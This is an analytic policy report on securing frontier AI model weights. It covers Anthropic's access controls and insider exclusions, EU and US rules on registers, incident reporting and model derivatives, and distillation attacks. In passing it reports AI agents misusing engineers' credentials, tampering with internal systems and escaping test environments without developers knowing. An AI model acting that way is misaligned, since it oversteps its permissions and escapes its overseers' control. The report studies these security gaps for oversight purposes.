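| Central monitoring | Collects logs and flags unusual patterns | Its system sends logs |
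| Network source rules | Reject operations on sensitive resources from unapproved networks | Anthropic has marked the resource as sensitive |

Most of these controls protect places, accounts or devices, which helps protect forgotten copies. The bandwidth limit and monitoring cover a leftover checkpoint in a well-guarded environment even if no one remembers it exists. The controls on employee devices and logins apply regardless of which file an attacker wants. None of the ten controls, as described, continues to protect a file once it has left Anthropic's systems.

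The storage restrictions matter most for completeness because they limit where new copies can appear. If they worked perfectly, every copy that Anthropic's staff made would stay inside the perimeter, where the other controls could reach it. Anthropic says the restrictions use the cloud provider's policy tools. Such tools usually restrict copying by account and destination without inspecting a file's contents, so they could plausibly stop a renamed or quantized copy too. They would not affect a copy that Anthropic deliberately placed outside the perimeter.

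Two-party approval depends more on labels. A fine-tuned variant in a researcher's project folder contains weights just as the released model does, but the approval rule applies to it only if someone has labeled it in the system as containing weights. Anthropic also redacted part of a footnote to this control for public safety. The missing text might describe exceptions or just technical detail.

The list describes the controls in place in February 2026, but Anthropic does not promise to keep each one. Earlier versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy specified required controls, an approach Anthropic dropped as too rigid. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises equally or more robust measures, with changes reported in its risk reports. It could therefore replace two-party approval with something it considered better and still keep its promise, but a claim about a second person's approval would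 no longer be true.

### Attackers outside the promise

Anthropic aims for ASL-3 weights to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft. It explicitly excludes state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can develop new attacks from unknown software flaws, and certain insiders. ASL-3 therefore offers no assurance that a major intelligence agency couldn't steal Claude.

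Anthropic defines "sophisticated insiders" by their permissions, not their skill. In one appendix, it excludes these insiders and also insiders with persistent access to systems that process weights. In a footnote to the next discussion of security, it defines sophisticated insiders as those who have persistent access or "can request time-limited access" to such systems. An engineer with no hacking skill would therefore count as a sophisticated insider if they could request an hour on one of these systems.

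The footnote excludes every employee with a legitimate route to the weights, including those whose requests go through two-party approval. An exclusion only for people with persistent access would cover hardly anyone if, as Anthropic says, nobody has standing access to critical systems. Two-party approval makes theft harder for a dishonest employee and for an outsider with an employee's stolen credentials, but Anthropic does not claim to be highly protected against the dishonest employee.

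Google, by contrast, recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that reach its critical levels for weapons, hacking or manipulation. This means RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, such as background checks and dedicated insider-risk teams. Measures to stop one person from getting access alone appear only at SL3, which Google reserves for models that speed up AI research. Google may still have a two-person rule, since it says its security commonly exceeds the recommended levels. It also says it follows the goals of RAND's levels and not the specific measures, so "SL2" in its framework doesn't guarantee every measure on RAND's list, such as keeping weights on servers.

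AI models may now be insiders too. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and look for concerning behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". The February report notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had very occasionally used login credentials in ways the user did not intend. According to SC Media, the August 2026 report raised the estimated risk of tampering with internal systems. An agent using an engineer's credentials may be able to request whatever the engineer can, in which case it would fit the footnote's definition.

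### Stricter security for riskier variants

The triage proposed in *Closing the AI Security Gap* would require a riskier variant to get more protection than the model it came from. None of the four developers has such a rule, though Anthropic already separates ASL-2 from ASL-3, and Google matches security levels to capabilities. Differential security would apply the same idea within one model's family.

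The argument is stronger for some variants than for others. Google protects weights because a thief could remove the safeguards. But if a competent thief could do that to the released model with a little fine-tuning, losing a helpful-only variant may not be much more dangerous than losing the released model. A variant with added skill is a more serious loss, because the thief would need the developer's training data and expertise to reproduce it. An unreleased model that is better than anything on sale is also a more serious loss.

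For helpful-only variants, misuse by insiders may be a bigger worry than theft. An employee who can query one already has a model that doesn't refuse requests, so they don't need to steal the weights. Anthropic recognises this problem in its recommendations for the most advanced systems, which include accounting for "internal tools that are less restricted than product surfaces" and restricting even the chief executive. Stricter security for these variants would therefore have to cover the endpoints used to query them as well as the weight files.

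Meta and Google object that stricter security would hinder development. Meta says that at its critical threshold, strictly limiting access to weights is "functionally incompatible" with active development, because a broader team has to work with the model. It will continue development only if it can first reduce the risk. Google cites "costs to innovation" as a reason not to go beyond SL2+ for hacking. Neither company quantifies the burden, so it is hard to judge how much the objection should count. It is most persuasive for safety research, because the people who need helpful-only models, model organisms and copies with readable activations are largely safety researchers, and a slow approval process would delay them first.

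Many variants are also weak or little used, as Anthropic notes about its own inventory. Giving a small misuse classifier the same protection as the flagship would waste effort, and staff who approve harmless requests all day will probably read the dangerous ones less carefully.

These are good arguments against maximum security for everything, but they also support sorting the variants. Sorting by measured capability brings back the timing gap in a worse form, because a researcher may make a variant on Monday and finish with it by Friday. A developer could instead sort variants by how they are made. Whoever starts the training job already knows whether it will remove refusals, use hazardous biological or hacking data, or begin from a model stronger than the flagship. If it will do any of these, the developer could put the output straight into stricter storage and move it out if a later test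 shows the precaution is unnecessary. This rule would cover variants that developers make dangerous on purpose, starting with the first checkpoint, but it couldn't replace testing because it would miss capabilities that appear unexpectedly.

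## What the law requires for stored copies

Developers' frameworks rarely mention backups or copies that other organisations hold, but European rules call for a record of every stored copy. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for signatories to have "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters [weights] across all devices and locations".

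### The register and the other five objectives

That phrase comes from Appendix 4.2 of the Code's safety and security chapter, which pairs six objectives with measures for meeting them. The measure for accountability is a secure internal register of all devices and locations that store weights. It covers weights on any disk, including Model M's 540 checkpoints, its base model, research variants, archives and backups. The wording doesn't limit the register to the developer's own buildings, so it should also include a cloud host's disks. However, the register lists devices and locations rather than files, so a developer could list the training cluster's shared storage once without counting the checkpoints on it or noting which of them lack refusals. An auditor could use the register to find that storage, but not to learn which copies it should contain.

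The Code also asks developers to control access on every device that stores weights, with an alert if someone copies them to a device the company doesn't manage. The alert should catch a researcher who copies a model to a personal laptop, but the Code doesn't require one for copies to another company cluster, which is probably how most research copies are made.

Weights should be encrypted in storage and in transit with at least 256-bit strength, and the keys should be kept in a dedicated security chip. Encryption is most useful for backups, archives and disks that leave the building. It does little to protect a checkpoint on shared storage if the system decrypts the file for anyone with a cluster account.

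Two of the objectives apply to copies that a program has loaded. Developers should decrypt weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. They should also, "as appropriate", run models on hardware that shields the weights during use and can prove what software it is running. These objectives cover serving copies and the copies that interpretability researchers load, and they rule out leaving a decrypted copy on a scratch disk. The remaining objective, physical security, involves admitting only necessary staff to data centres and inspecting the sites for unauthorised people and devices. These measures protect every copy in the building, including any missing from the register.

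Signatories may replace any of the listed measures with an alternative that achieves the same objective, and may phase measures in as a model becomes more capable. A developer could therefore omit the register, but it would have to justify the substitute to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. A good substitute is hard to imagine, since accounting for copies requires some kind of list.

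### Which versions count as "the model"

Under the Code's glossary, one model can have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. In the context of risk, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the systemic risk, including the most advanced versions, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. The glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum list, so a signatory can't treat these three groups as exhaustive.

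For Model M, this covers the released model, the helpful-only variant and the compressed copies that serve customers. A checkpoint from the last week of training should count too, although the definition doesn't mention checkpoints. Early checkpoints and model organisms are less certain cases. They count if they contribute to the systemic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether they do. Whether a distilled student is a version of M is a separate legal question.

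This improves on the developers' own frameworks because the definition explicitly includes versions without safeguards, so readers don't have to infer that they count.

### The exemption for weaker versions

A model is exempt from the Code's whole security commitment if it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because nobody needs to steal a model when a better one is free. For this comparison, however, the glossary defines "model" as "a single model version". So although a developer assesses the risk of M's versions together, each version can become exempt separately.

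Suppose the best downloadable model scores 70 on a general test of capability, and a new one that scores 79 comes out six months later. The scores below are invented, and the table assumes that each file counts as a version of M.

| Version of Model M | Score | Covered at first? | Covered six months later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model at 16 bits | 80 | Yes | Yes |
| Helpful-only variant | 80 | Yes | Yes |
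| Serving copy at 4 bits | 78 | Yes | No |
| Checkpoint from day 85 | 76 | Yes | No |
| Base model, before fine-tuning | 62 | No | No |
| Distilled student | 55 | No | No |
| Checkpoint from day 30 | 40 | No | No |

It seems reasonable to drop the student and the early checkpoint, but dropping the base model would be a mistake, because a thief could fine-tune it into something close to the released model. When developers evaluate systemic risk, the Code requires them to bring out a model's full capabilities, with fine-tuning if necessary, but the exemption doesn't specify that models must be compared this way. The AI Office could reasonably insist on it, since signatories agree to interpret every commitment in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk.

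A single score also hides differences between skills. If the developer fine-tuned the student on hacking data, it might still score 55 overall but be better at hacking than any downloadable model. The exemption doesn't make clear whether a version has to be worse at every skill or only worse overall. Requiring it to be worse at every dangerous skill would fit the exemption's purpose better, because a thief might want the student only for hacking.

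The register is part of the security commitment, so the exemption also means that a developer doesn't have to list copies of exempt versions. An official who finds no entry for a checkpoint can't tell from the register whether the developer exempted it or forgot to list it. A short list of exempt versions with reasons would solve this, but the Code doesn't require one.

For all other versions, the developer must protect the weights until it makes them publicly available for download or securely deletes them. This duty continues if the developer takes the model off the market, or deletes the main copy but keeps a backup. Anthropic's pledge to preserve its models' weights therefore extends its security duty under the Code until a more capable open-weight model is released.

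### A voluntary code and an internal register

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the register. Meta is not listed. It still has to comply with the AI Act but can do so by other means, so it may not keep such a register. Even for signatories, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles.

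A signatory must give the AI Office a report on each model by the time it puts the model on the market, with a short grace period in some cases. The report describes the security measures and the versions on the market or in use. It doesn't have to contain the register, and the public gets at most a summary. If a model never goes on the market, which is Anthropic's plan for Model 2, it might not get its own report.

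The AI Office has to ask to see the register. The Code's list of documents to keep ready for such requests doesn't name the register. The list covers the model's architecture, its evaluations and its safety mitigations, which the Code treats separately from security. The register falls under a more general duty to keep track of risk-reduction measures, and signatories may compile that information when the AI Office requests it. But a register made after the request can't have kept anyone accountable for earlier copies, so a developer would have a poor argument for waiting until then to create one.

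### What the Commission has asked so far

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists powers to demand information, get access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) puts the evaluation unit at only 36 staff.

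The AI Office sent its first information requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more plausible, because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies had received requests. Mondaq links the figure of 30 to questions about training data and copyright, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer questions about security.

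Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts with AI Lab Security Requests* reports that the Commission wants evidence of how developers stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model. This is close to asking where the weights are, but none of these accounts mentions a request for the register. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient. An evaluation would show what the model can do, but probably not how many copies exist.

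The companies replied, and the AI Office was still analysing the answers in November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped their test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked the full picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. That is discouraging for the register, because a developer can't list a copy if it doesn't know that an agent has made one.

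The AI Office may also hear about copies from employees. Mätzler mentioned a new whistleblower tool in December, which someone who knew of an unregistered checkpoint could use. Etailment reports that the Commission is also building secure environments for its own tests. If those tests need the weights and not just an endpoint, developers would have to list the Commission's machines on their registers.

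### California's duty to describe security

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer is large if its annual revenue, counting affiliates, is above $500 million and it has at least one model that took, or will take, more than 10^26 operations to train. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists ten subjects for the framework, including practices to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers storing a model as well as using it, so it may cover risk from a copy that nobody runs.

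California's law does not set a minimum standard of security. According to a California Legislature analysis, developers only have to say whether and how they manage the risks. A framework could leave out registers, backups and checkpoints and still address the subject. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, may go further. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, said the New York bill required companies to have reasonable cybersecurity protections. New York later amended the bill, so this description may not fit the final Act.

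SB 53 could still make access claims legally risky. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk or comply with their frameworks. California's Attorney General, who enforces the law, might call a claim of restricted access misleading if everyone with a cluster account can read a late checkpoint, as in the earlier example of Model M. The developer would have a defence if it made the claim in good faith and the claim was reasonable under the circumstances. This gives some protection to a developer that didn't know about the checkpoint, but a court might find it unreasonable to make the claim without checking.

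Outsiders may struggle to spot the problem because developers can redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

### What "unreleased" means for a model on sale

SB 53 doesn't define "unreleased", and the word is ambiguous for a closed model that customers can already use. If release means launching the model, its weights count as released from launch day. If release means publishing the weights, they remain unreleased as long as the developer keeps them secret.

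The second reading is much more likely to be what the legislature meant. The security clause refers to unreleased weights, not to the weights of unreleased models. It would be strange for the duty to end at launch, when the weights are just as secret and many more people know that the model is worth stealing. The first reading has some support, because a developer that deploys a new model must publish its "release date", and deployment includes letting customers use the model without giving them the weights. In that clause, "release" seems to mean launch.

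Most of the copies that access claims tend to overlook would be covered under both readings. Base models, internal checkpoints and helpful-only variants aren't normally sold, so they are unreleased. A copy lent to outside testers should also stay unreleased, because the law doesn't count access mainly for evaluation as deployment. Under the first reading, only the file behind the public product and the copies that serve customers would lose coverage.

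The EU Code also uses "unreleased" without defining it, but the meaning is clearer there. The Code's security commitment applies until the weights are available for download or securely deleted, so the weights of a closed model on sale must still count as unreleased.

The compute threshold in SB 53 may exclude some early checkpoints. The law defines a "model weight" as a number in a frontier model, and a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. If M's training uses 3 × 10^26 operations at a steady rate over 90 days, it reaches the threshold on day 30. Read literally, the law doesn't cover the 180 checkpoints from before then, though this gap is probably minor. California's Department of Technology must review the definition of "frontier model" every year, starting by January 2027, but the law doesn't require it to review the meaning of "unreleased".

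### Reporting a theft

Under the EU Code, the theft of weights is a reportable incident in itself. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, explicitly including the exfiltration of weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved. Exfiltration covers both unauthorised access to weights in secure storage and their transfer out of it, whether by a person or by the model.

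Under the clause of California's law that covers model weights, unauthorised access or theft is a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The developer must then report the incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Suppose someone steals M's helpful-only variant on 1 March and the developer finds out on 10 March. The EU Code requires the developer's first report by 15 March, but California's clause on weights doesn't require one yet. If the thief uses the model to attack a hospital in September and patients are hurt, California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers this. The developer may never find out, because it gets no logs from a stolen copy.

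Starting in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. A summary that lists no thefts of model weights would be weak evidence that none had occurred.

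## When a derivative counts as the same model

Whether a claim about Model M covers its distilled student depends on what counts as M. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) found no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one. Any line therefore has to suit a purpose. An access claim is meant to assure people that certain abilities are out of the wrong hands, so the line should depend on how much of M's ability a thief would get by taking the derivative.

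### Four tests

Under a lineage test, a file counts as M if someone computed it from M's weights, however much they changed the numbers afterwards. Lineage is the easiest test to use in a register because it requires no evaluation, and the answer is available as soon as training starts and never changes. Its weakness is that it ignores danger, so a copy of M retrained until it can only sort email still counts.

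The test is more workable if it counts only files made directly from M's weights. This excludes a student model distilled from text that M generated, even though the student also comes from M's weights in a loose sense. If the test counted outputs, nearly every new model would be a derivative of several competitors, because the public internet is now full of text written by models.

A compute test compares the amount of compute used for added training with the amount used to train M. If M took 3 × 10^26 operations, fine-tuning it with 10^23 adds about 0.03%, and the result is still M. Further training half as large as the original run would make a new model. The test appeals to regulators because engineers can estimate the figure before training starts. However, it doesn't measure how much the added training changes M's behaviour, and removing M's refusals might take very little compute.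 Pacchiardi and colleagues treat compute as a stand-in for change in behaviour and recommend experiments to test how well it predicts that change.

The compute test also gives an odd result for secrecy. Suppose the developer adds reinforcement learning that uses 40% as much compute as M's original training. The new weights may be the most valuable file in the company, but a test with a cutoff at one third would classify them as a different model, so a claim about M would not cover them.

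Under a capability test, a file counts as M if it can do whatever made M dangerous. This test comes closest to the harm people worry about, and it catches a dangerous student model that has none of M's weights. It also catches a rival's model that reached the same level independently, so it is more useful for deciding how much protection a file needs than for deciding whether it is the same model. The test also depends on evaluations, which take time and can miss abilities the testers failed to bring out.

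A recoverability test covers files that are weak now but easy to improve, such as M's base model. A file counts as the same model if someone could use it to restore M's dangerous abilities for a small fraction of what it would cost to build them from scratch.

Researchers can measure recoverability by attacking a model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted relearning the subject through as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of it, over ten times better than existing methods that suppress knowledge after a model has acquired it. So two models can score equally badly on a biology test even though one would relearn the subject far more easily. The result applies only to the attacks tried, and a better fine-tuning method could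 make the knowledge easier to recover from the same weights.

### Six derivatives of Model M

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that engineers train while leaving the original weights unchanged. The software combines the two when it runs the model. A merged model is a weighted average of several models with the same architecture, usually ones fine-tuned from the same base model. In the table below, "Yes" means the file counts as M.

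| Derivative | Lineage | Compute | Capability | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copy | Yes | Yes, little or no training | Yes, with a small loss | Yes |
| Helpful-only variant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, nothing to restore |
| Adapter file on its own | Yes, trained through M's weights | Yes | No | Only with M's weights |
| Merged model | Yes, with several parents | Yes, averaging needs no training | Usually | Usually, and sometimes exactly |
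| Student distilled in-house | No, unless it started from M's weights | No, trained separately | Varies by size and subject | Limited by its size |
| Student distilled by an outsider | No | No, trained separately | Varies by size and subject | Limited by its size |

All four tests give the same result for the 4-bit copy and the helpful-only variant, so a developer would have no good reason to leave either out of a claim about M. The evidence on the 4-bit copy's capability is strong. Kurtic, Marques and colleagues, in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2025), ran more than 500,000 evaluations on quantized versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. Quantizing weights and activations to 8-bit integers reduced accuracy by 1% to 3%, and quantizing only the weights to 4 bits did about as well. Liu, Sun and colleagues, in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025), found that models trained to reason at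 length also lost almost no accuracy at 4 bits per weight. Using fewer bits carried a serious risk of lower accuracy, especially on hard tasks. Both groups tested open models, but there is little reason to expect closed ones to behave very differently.

Testing a file by itself can be misleading, as the adapter shows. Suppose one of M's weight matrices has 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns, or 268 million numbers. A common kind of adapter represents its change to that matrix as the product of two thin matrices, one 16,384 by 16 and the other 16 by 16,384. Together they have 524,288 numbers, about 0.2% of the original. At that ratio, an adapter for all of M takes up 4 gigabytes. The adapter does nothing without M, but to someone who already has a stolen copy of M, one that makes the model better at hacking could be worth as much as the training that produced the adapter. It therefore makes more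 sense to classify an adapter by what M can do with it attached.

A thief who steals a merged model may be able to undo the merge. If an engineer averages M with a sibling S in equal parts, each weight in the merged file is (M + S)/2. A thief who also has S can double each merged weight and subtract the corresponding weight in S to recover M, apart from rounding errors. This attack is unlikely because it requires both S and the exact proportions, but it means the protection of a merged file depends partly on how well the developer guards S.

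### How much a student keeps

The tests' results differ most for student models. The best-known public figures on them come from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In January 2025 it published R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights, and several smaller models it had fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples, most of them generated by R1. The table gives DeepSeek's own scores for R1 and two of these students.

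| Test | R1 | Student with 32 billion weights | Student with 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 72.6% | 28.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 62.1% | 33.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 65.9% | 57.2% | 16.9% |

The larger student has about a twentieth as many weights as R1 and reached 87% to 91% of R1's scores. The smallest student reached 36% of R1's mathematics score. It showed hardly any of R1's science ability, after allowing for the 25% that guessing would score on GPQA's four-option questions.

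These percentages overstate what passed from R1 to its students, because DeepSeek started from open models in Alibaba's Qwen family that had already learned a lot in pretraining. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, without R1's outputs, the model reached 47% on AIME. On that comparison, distillation added about 26 points. The scores also cover mathematics, science questions and short programs, not tasks like breaking into a network over several days. R1 is an old model by now, and the table doesn't give an exact retention rate for M.

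Still, M's students differ too much for an access claim to group them all together. A student with 32 billion weights could be nearly as good as M in the subject it was trained on, while one with 1.5 billion might be nearly useless. The developer can also make a student by cutting layers out of M and distilling M into what is left. That student does contain some of M's weights, so it passes the lineage test, although the developer might describe it only as "distilled" in the product announcement.

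### Two names for one model

Product names don't reliably show which weights a product uses. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as "the same underlying model as Fable 5", with safeguards lifted in some areas. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 sends certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected such transfers in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

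The phrase "the same underlying model" allows for some differences, such as how far each product's copy is compressed. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of Anthropic's report, more definitely calls the weights identical.

The restricted list of Mythos 5 users therefore limits who can access the model's endpoint but does not affect how exposed its weights are. Anthropic has to run enough copies to meet public demand for Fable 5, and a thief who took the weights from any server running one would have the weights of Mythos 5.

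OpenAI's naming misleads in the opposite direction. GPT-5.4-Cyber sounds like GPT-5.4 with a different setting, but OpenAI describes it as "purposely fine-tuned for additional cyber capabilities" and, in a description quoted by Willison (2026), as a variant "trained to be cyber-permissive". According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026), the new abilities include binary reverse engineering, or working out what a compiled program does without its source code.

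Fine-tuning changes weights, so the Cyber variant has its own weights, whether OpenAI stores them as a full copy or as an adapter. The variant passes the lineage test, and on the capability test it exceeds GPT-5.4 in the field that matters most. OpenAI has not said how much compute the fine-tuning took, but it was presumably a tiny part of GPT-5.4's total. A claim about GPT-5.4's weights should cover the variant, but a reader can't tell from the name whether it does.

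A register could avoid the confusion by identifying files with a cryptographic hash, a short string that software computes from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash even if they have different names. But changing a single weight changes the whole hash, so hashes don't help identify derivatives. The register needs a separate field that names each derivative's parent.

### What the EU counts as the same model

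The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) start a model's life at its large pretraining run and treat anything the developer does with it afterwards as part of the same model. The Commission chose this broad reading because techniques such as distillation, quantisation and merging make it hard to say where one model ends. When another company changes the model, a compute threshold determines whether the result is a new model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, confirms that this threshold applies only to other companies. The legal duty to keep a model secure lasts for its whole life, so it should extend to M's 4-bit copies, adapters, merges and helpful-only variants.

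It is less clear whether the in-house student counts as the same model. The guidelines mention distillation among the ways a developer builds "a model", which suggests that the student belongs to M. But if the student had its own large pretraining run, it arguably began as a separate model with that run. The guidelines' annex also allows for the parent in distillation to be a different model from the student.

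The answer matters because the stricter duties probably wouldn't apply to the student if it counted as a separate model. Suppose the 25-billion-weight student trains on 10 trillion tokens, of which M wrote 100 billion. The guidelines' formula of six operations per weight per token gives an estimated 1.5 × 10^24 operations for training. The developer must also count the compute used to generate private training data, including any data it discarded. At two operations per weight per token, M's 100 billion tokens add 2 × 10^23, for a total of 1.7 × 10^24, about a sixth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The developer doesn't have to count the 3 × 10^26 operations that went into training M. The Commission could still designate the student as a systemic-risk model based on its capabilities.

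Another company that modifies M becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of M's training compute. For M, that cutoff would be 10^26 operations. If the company doesn't know M's compute and can't estimate it, the cutoff falls to a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A developer that keeps its compute figures secret can therefore lower the cutoff for its customers by a factor of about 30.

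The European Commission admits that few modifications currently meet the threshold. Its *General FAQ* explains that the threshold is set high to spare most companies that fine-tune models. Below the threshold, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), responsibility implicitly stays with the original developer, unless the company that modified the model sells it under its own name or trademark.

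This rule allocates paperwork and safety duties between companies. It doesn't test whether a modified file is safe to lose, so a developer would be misusing it by citing it to exclude a fine-tuned variant from an access claim. According to a footnote in the guidelines, when a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified it. On that view, an adapter that a customer trains on M but that never leaves the developer's servers could count as the developer's modification. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that a later FAQ from the AI Office also links responsibility to operational control.

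None of this guidance is binding. The Commission will base its enforcement on it, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

### American laws, in force and abandoned

California's SB 53 has no separate category for derivatives, but its method of counting compute has much the same effect. The count toward the 10^26-operation threshold for a frontier model includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A lightly fine-tuned version of M starts with M's 3 × 10^26 operations, so it is a frontier model from the first step of fine-tuning. A student's count starts from zero, and M's example student would reach less than 2% of the threshold.

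New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally defined frontier models to include any model distilled from one, if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* summarises the distillation clause as covering the use of a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities.

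Hochul signed an amended version of the Act on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that it removed the distillation clause from the definition and adopted California's wording almost verbatim. Cooley points out that a model whose pretraining falls below the threshold could still pass it once later training is counted. When the amended Act takes effect in January 2027, a model distilled from M will count as a frontier model in New York only if its own training uses more than 10^26 operations.

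California had considered a more explicit approach in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill defined a "covered model derivative" to include unmodified copies, copies with changes other than fine-tuning, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations. A copy fine-tuned with more than that could become a covered model in its own right. Developers would have had to protect a covered model and any derivatives they controlled against unauthorised access. That wording suits access claims well, because it includes ordinary copies and limits the duty to files in the developer's custody. But the definition covered only copies, so a distilled student model would not have qualified.

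The federal government also tried to regulate weights directly. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May, shortly before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. The rule would have done little about distillation, because a foreign company that buys answers from an API receives no weights.

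| Rule | Status | Fine-tuned copy of M | Student distilled from M |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, developer's own changes | Current, not binding | Same model | Probably the same model |
| EU guidelines, other companies' changes | Current, not binding | New provider above a third of M's compute | Not addressed directly |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Frontier model, because M's compute counts | Only above 10^26 operations of its own |
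| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | Replaced in March 2026 | Not addressed separately | Covered if similar in capability and above $5 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, amended | From January 2027 | As in California | As in California |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Derivative, up to 3 × 10^25 operations | Not addressed |

The American laws that remain would cover M's helpful-only variant but probably not a student model that had learned most of M's hacking skill.

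### Students that outsiders train

An outsider can distil M without access to its weights by sending it a large number of tasks and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made a similar accusation in a February 2026 memo to the US House of Representatives' committee on China, saying that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party services that hid where the requests came from.

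These are allegations by competitors. Anthropic's figures come to about 670 exchanges per account. An enthusiastic programmer might have that many in a few weeks, so such a campaign could blend in with ordinary traffic.

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and training on them brings a real improvement on tests of coding, hacking or biology in which the model acts as an agent. That number looks small next to the 16 million exchanges, although one transcript of an agent at work may contain many exchanges.

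The improvement is harder to check because it happens in a model that Anthropic doesn't have. Anthropic estimates it by fine-tuning its own base models, as students, on transcripts from its products, with and without its defences. One defence replaces the model's private reasoning with a summary. Another rewrites the short explanations a model gives between tool uses, since these also help a student model learn. With the defences on, the student models improved clearly less at coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. ai.rud.is adds that the defences covered only Fable 5 at the time, presumably meaning the newer one, and that Anthropic called them "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

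Controls on weights don't help against distillation, because the attacker uses the product as customers do. Two-party approval applies to requests for the weight file, and the attacker doesn't make one. Limits on outgoing data don't help either. Ten thousand transcripts of 50,000 tokens each, at about four bytes per token, come to 2 gigabytes of text, which is a thousandth of M's size, and the developer routinely sends text to customers. Identity checks, usage limits and changes to the outputs can make distillation slower or less effective, but these are controls on endpoints rather than weights.

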